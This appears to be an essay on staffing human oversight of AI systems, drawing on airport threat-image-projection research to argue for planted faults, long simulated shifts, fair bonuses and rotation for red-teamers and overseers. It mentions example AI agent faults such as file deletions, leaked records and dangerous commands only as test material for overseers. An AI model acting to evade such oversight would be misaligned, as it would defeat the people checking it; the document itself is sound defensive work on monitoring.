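A trial is a better guide than a CV when choosing red-teamers, but it has to be long enough that bad luck doesn't rule out many people who could do the job. If every attempt independently had a 1 in 29 chance of success, the average in Gray Swan's 2025 competition, a candidate would have a 35% chance of finding nothing in 30 attempts and a 3% chance of finding nothing in 100.

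The trial could start with an older version of the system whose faults the employer already knows, so that candidates' scores are comparable. It could then move to the current version to see who finds new faults. A candidate who reports ten faults, nine of them already known, adds less than one who reports five, four of them new. Choosing people this way also favours candidates whose backgrounds differ from the existing team's.

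The type of bonus can change which red-teamer earns more. Suppose one submits 40 successful variations on a single attack, and another finds three unrelated faults. A bonus of €20 per successful attack would pay the first €800 and the second €60, while €200 per new fault would pay them €200 and €600. Serious faults should earn more, and red-teamers still need hourly pay so that they are paid for careful searches that find nothing. The repetitive attacks by Anthropic's crowdworkers support paying for novelty, but no experiment has compared these bonuses.

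### How airports plant threats

Airports have some of the best-documented planted tests. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag. Screeners know this happens, but not to which bags. When they see a threat, they press a button, and the machine shows whether it was planted. If it was, they examine the bag again without the added image, and if it wasn't, colleagues search the bag. The machine also alerts screeners when they have missed a planted image, according to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*.

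Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to the X-ray machine (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) examined whether these scores can be trusted so much. They analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw over four years at a European airport. The machines added these images to 2.9% of bags.

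A score based on a few images depends too much on luck, because some threats are much easier to see than others. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. About 100 images per person gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for someone's job.

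A standard formula predicts how a test's reliability grows with its length. If a test has reliability *r*, one that is *k* times as long has reliability *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). If a test with 100 images has a reliability of 0.7, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 images and reaching 0.9 takes about 390. The formula matched the airport's data well.

The test became less useful as scores rose, because high scores no longer separated screeners clearly. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 93 images in the first half-year and 189 in the last, when most screeners were finding around nine in ten planted threats. They may have become better at the job or come to recognise the stored images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

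To check whether the scores predicted performance outside the test, the researchers compared them with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of these items. Each one-standard-deviation increase in a screener's score on planted images raised the odds of catching an item by a factor of nearly 1.5. For an average screener, that would mean a rise from 79% to about 85%. Scores on planted images are therefore a useful indicator of a screener's ability, but they overstate it, because hit rates were higher on planted images than in the covert tests.

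One reason may be that planted images can look wrong. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of them. The screeners judged about a third to have a visible flaw, such as a weapon that appeared to pass through a shoe, or to show an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener could learn to look for these flaws instead of threats.

### Whether planted tests improve detection

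Planted tests may also help people find real threats by making threats seem less rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss more targets when targets are rare. People wanted more evidence before reporting a rare target, but they were not consistently worse at telling targets from other things. For example, a person might catch 84% of faults with a 16% false alarm rate. If that person became more reluctant to raise an alarm, the rates might fall to 58% and 4%, even though their signal detection score, which measures how well they tell faults from non-faults, would be about 2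 in both cases. Expecting more faults might correct this reluctance, but more training in what a fault looks like would not.

Feedback can make people more reluctant to report finding something. The shift was larger in studies that gave feedback after every item, probably because nearly all of it confirmed that nothing was there. Airport machines avoid most of this problem by giving feedback only after an alarm or a planted image. The average shift may be exaggerated, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

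In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested planted targets on students who searched for rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, the planted targets raised the hit rate on ordinary items from 68.0% to 75.6% without a significant change in false alarms. But when students had to look for both a T and an O, and every planted target was a T, they became no better at finding an O. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling whichever letter the researchers had planted more often, which may explain this.

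Chen and Howe had less encouraging results when they compared the two-reader system with a single reader who also received many planted targets, so that 44% of the images contained one. In their more realistic experiment, which used shapes resembling tumours, the planted targets raised both hits and false alarms. They found no convincing improvement in people's ability to tell targets from non-targets, and advised against a clinical trial. Their groups were small, and airports plant far fewer threats, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit at lower rates.

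The case for planted tests is therefore stronger as a way to measure attention than as a way to improve it.

### What carries over to AI

Measuring any overseer's hit rate precisely takes many tests. Someone who catches 16 of 20 planted faults scores 80%, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. If 3% of items contain planted faults, 100 tests require more than 3,300 items. A remote agent or a busy chatbot supervisor might see that many in a few months, but a programmer who approves 20 commands each working day would need about eight months. A simulator can supply faults faster, though people may be more alert in it.

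Planted Ts didn't help people find Os, so an overseer who practises only on spotting an AI agent's file deletions may get no better at noticing leaked records or wrong purchases. AI companies should base planted faults on many kinds of real incident and change them as the system changes. Planted faults can't prepare overseers for a fault that nobody has imagined, but companies can add new ones as red-teamers discover them.

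Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate a false alarm rate for airport screeners, because screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized bottles. An AI company can calculate one for its overseers by having a second person review every intervention. Since almost all actions are sound, the rate is roughly the number of sound actions the overseer stopped divided by the total number of actions.

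A planted fault must do no damage if the overseer misses it, so the system has to intercept a planted dangerous command even if the overseer approves it. The fault should also look like ordinary work. Covert tests are still necessary, because baggage screeners who see only planted threats may assume that a bag is safe once the machine shows that nothing was planted. To covertly test the overseer of a medical chatbot, a colleague could occasionally pose as a patient.

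The main difference is that an X-ray screener examines one picture at a time, while someone overseeing an agent may need to know twenty earlier actions to understand a dangerous one. Nobody has shown that 100 tests are enough for overseeing agents. Anthropic's coding study shows that planting dangerous commands is feasible, but it used only one per person, which is far too few to score anyone.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors to test whether people who oversee agents catch them, and suggest that a miss could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people work to satisfy it. A single miss can prompt a break with little harm, but it would be an unfair basis for deciding someone's pay.

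### Preparing overseers

Screeners need training to reach and maintain a high level of detection, according to several studies cited in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*. Some of that training can teach them what is normal. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, novices who had learned to recognise 14 kinds of permitted item could search simulated bags effectively. This approach might suit AI oversight, where nobody can list every fault in advance. A trainee could study many ordinary agent sessions before seeing any that went wrong.

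Overseers also need to know which outputs to check most closely. In workshops that Faas and colleagues ran, people had 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred approaches such as learning the AI's weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. Training can teach such approaches, although the workshops didn't measure which caught the most errors.

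A simulated shift should be long and mostly uneventful. In an experiment with simulated security cameras, people missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours, according to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013). A half-hour test full of faults would not reveal that weakness. People also differ a good deal in how well they spot rare targets, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* supports testing for this ability before hiring.

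The simulation should continue after the alarm so that the trainee has to take over. A doctor who stops a medical chat must work out what the patient has already read, correct it and decide whether the patient needs urgent care. A programmer who stops an agent must find out what it changed and reverse those changes. An examiner can score how quickly the trainee first acts, whether that action is right, and what the trainee overlooks. The argument for such practice draws on Bainbridge's point that people take over when a system is already in trouble, and on analogy with other safety work. No one has directly tested such practice with people who oversee AI agents.

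Mitchell and colleagues also propose that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. A programmer might spend half a day a week fixing bugs unaided. If the employer scored this work, the scores would also begin to provide the missing evidence on whether overseeing agents erodes people's skills.

### How long a shift should last

European rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray images, followed by at least ten minutes away from them, according to CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre. Research on screeners suggests that this limit is stricter than necessary. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* found that performance in a simulated task did not fall over an hour, with or without breaks, though people felt less distressed with breaks.

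*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a field study of airport screeners that lasted about four months. In one group, 22 screeners could work for up to an hour at a time, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. Both groups found about 86% of planted threats. In the first group, the hit rate fell over time only when the workload was high. Those screeners also worked faster and sent fewer bags for a search, which suggests that they were saving effort. The researchers concluded that sessions of 30 to 40 minutes would be feasible for most people.

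Screeners in the longer group could stop when they felt tired, which may have protected their scores. They were also making a decision every few seconds, so the result is weak evidence about someone who watches an agent for an hour with nothing to decide. Before adopting the same session length, an AI company should use the study's method to check whether its own staff miss planted faults late in a shift. Limiting the workload may matter as much as limiting the time. A good rota can't make up for poor selection, because differences between screeners explained several times more of the variation in hit rates than time, workload, date and time of day combined.

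### Authority and pay

An overseer who spots a fault must be able to stop the system without asking permission. Employers can test this with a drill in which the right response is to halt a service at a busy time. If a manager restarts the service before anyone has investigated, the overseer has little authority. Overseers who stop the system for a sensible reason should not lose pay if they turn out to be wrong.

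Bonuses for catching faults are one option, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. In the laboratory experiments in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but target frequency had a stronger effect. A bonus based only on faults caught would encourage overseers to raise needless alarms. A bonus based on the number of actions approved would be worse, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets.

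### Rotation and separation

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers between tasks to relieve fatigue, and separating oversight from any role that benefits when the system's work is approved. These aims can conflict in a small company, where the easiest person to rotate into oversight is often a developer who built the system and wants it to succeed. Rotation can also bring in someone who lacks the knowledge to judge the work.

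Airport screeners show how to avoid both problems. At the airport in the 2025 study, they rotated among four checkpoint posts about every 20 minutes. All four posts are part of the same security job, and none gives a screener a reason to let a dangerous bag through.

Combining oversight with other work doesn't automatically make it more bearable. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors who oversaw an AI's conversations while also teaching classes and grading exercises. Some learned from the conversations and used them to reflect on their own teaching. But one said that oversight "didn't feel like it was the job of a tutor", and the tutors mentioned it less and less in weekly meetings. People may neglect oversight when it feels like a distraction from their real job.

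The table sorts common moves between roles by risk. The ratings are inferences from what each job requires, because no study has followed people through these moves.

| Move | Risk | What the employer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator to rater in the same field | Low | Calibrate them on the new instructions |
| Overseer to the same work without AI | Low | Check the work as usual |
| Annotator or rater to overseer | Needs retraining | Give a long simulated shift with rare faults |
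| Annotator to red-teamer | Needs retraining | Run a trial that rewards original ideas |
| Anyone to violent or sexual material | Needs new consent | Explain the material and accept a refusal |
| Red-teamer judging their own attacks | Conflict of interest | Have someone else decide |
| Overseer auditing their own decisions | Conflict of interest | Give the audit to a colleague |
| Product manager approving a system whose launch earns them a bonus | Conflict of interest | Give the decision to someone with no stake in the launch |

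Even a suitable person may need time to adjust to a new role. Research on rare targets suggests that people carry their expectations from one task to the next. A red-teamer who has spent two weeks finding faults may raise too many alarms as an overseer, while an overseer who has approved thousands of sound actions may be slow to flag faults as an annotator. Chen and Howe note that in visual searches this effect fades over a few dozen items, so a short practice session may be enough. Retraining won't remove a conflict of interest, because someone who knows how to do the job may still have a reason to do it badly.

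### An illustration with 20 people

Suppose a company with 20 people runs a chatbot that answers patients' questions from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. on weekdays. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has tested this arrangement.

| Main role | People | Possible second role | What comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation | 6, including 2 senior clinicians who adjudicate | Rating, for 3 of the junior annotators | A month of accurate annotation, then calibration as raters |
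| Rating | 3 | Annotation in a subject they know | A subject test and calibration as annotators |
| Red-teaming | 4, half clinical and half technical | Annotation between campaigns | Calibration; they never label their own attacks |
| Live oversight | 7 clinicians | Red-teaming, for 2 of them | Six months as an overseer, then a red-teaming trial |

Two overseers must be on duty at all times. The company splits the day into two six-hour shifts with three overseers each. Two watch while the third takes a break, and they rotate every 20 minutes, so each person watches for 40 minutes and then has 20 minutes off, or four hours of watching per shift. The seventh overseer covers absences and otherwise answers patients without the chatbot. Everyone takes this role one week in seven, which gives them a full week of unaided practice as long as nobody is ill.

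An overseer who sees 15 chats an hour for 20 hours a week sees 300 chats. Planting scripted faults in 3% of them gives nine tests a week, or about 100 in 11 weeks. One senior clinician writes the scripts, and software plays both the patient and the chatbot. All the overseers can receive the same nine scripts, as long as they don't discuss them until everyone has finished. After 11 weeks, the scores are reliable enough to suggest who might need help, but not to justify dismissing anyone. After an overseer takes part in a red-teaming campaign, the company gives them a simulated shift of mostly ordinary chats before they return to real patients.

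Two of the three main raters compare each new version of the chatbot with the old one. They never supply training data, because a model trained on raters' choices may suit those raters better than other people. OpenAI found little sign of this problem with InstructGPT, but the precaution takes almost no extra effort.

The two senior clinicians are the weak point because they settle disputed labels, judge the red-teamers' attacks and write the planted tests. An error in one person's medical knowledge could affect all three tasks. They can check each other's work, but they may miss the same errors. An outside clinician could spend one day a month reviewing a sample of their work, including some cases on which they agreed. Neither senior clinician should receive a bonus for launching on time, and the head of product should not be able to overrule them when they block a release.
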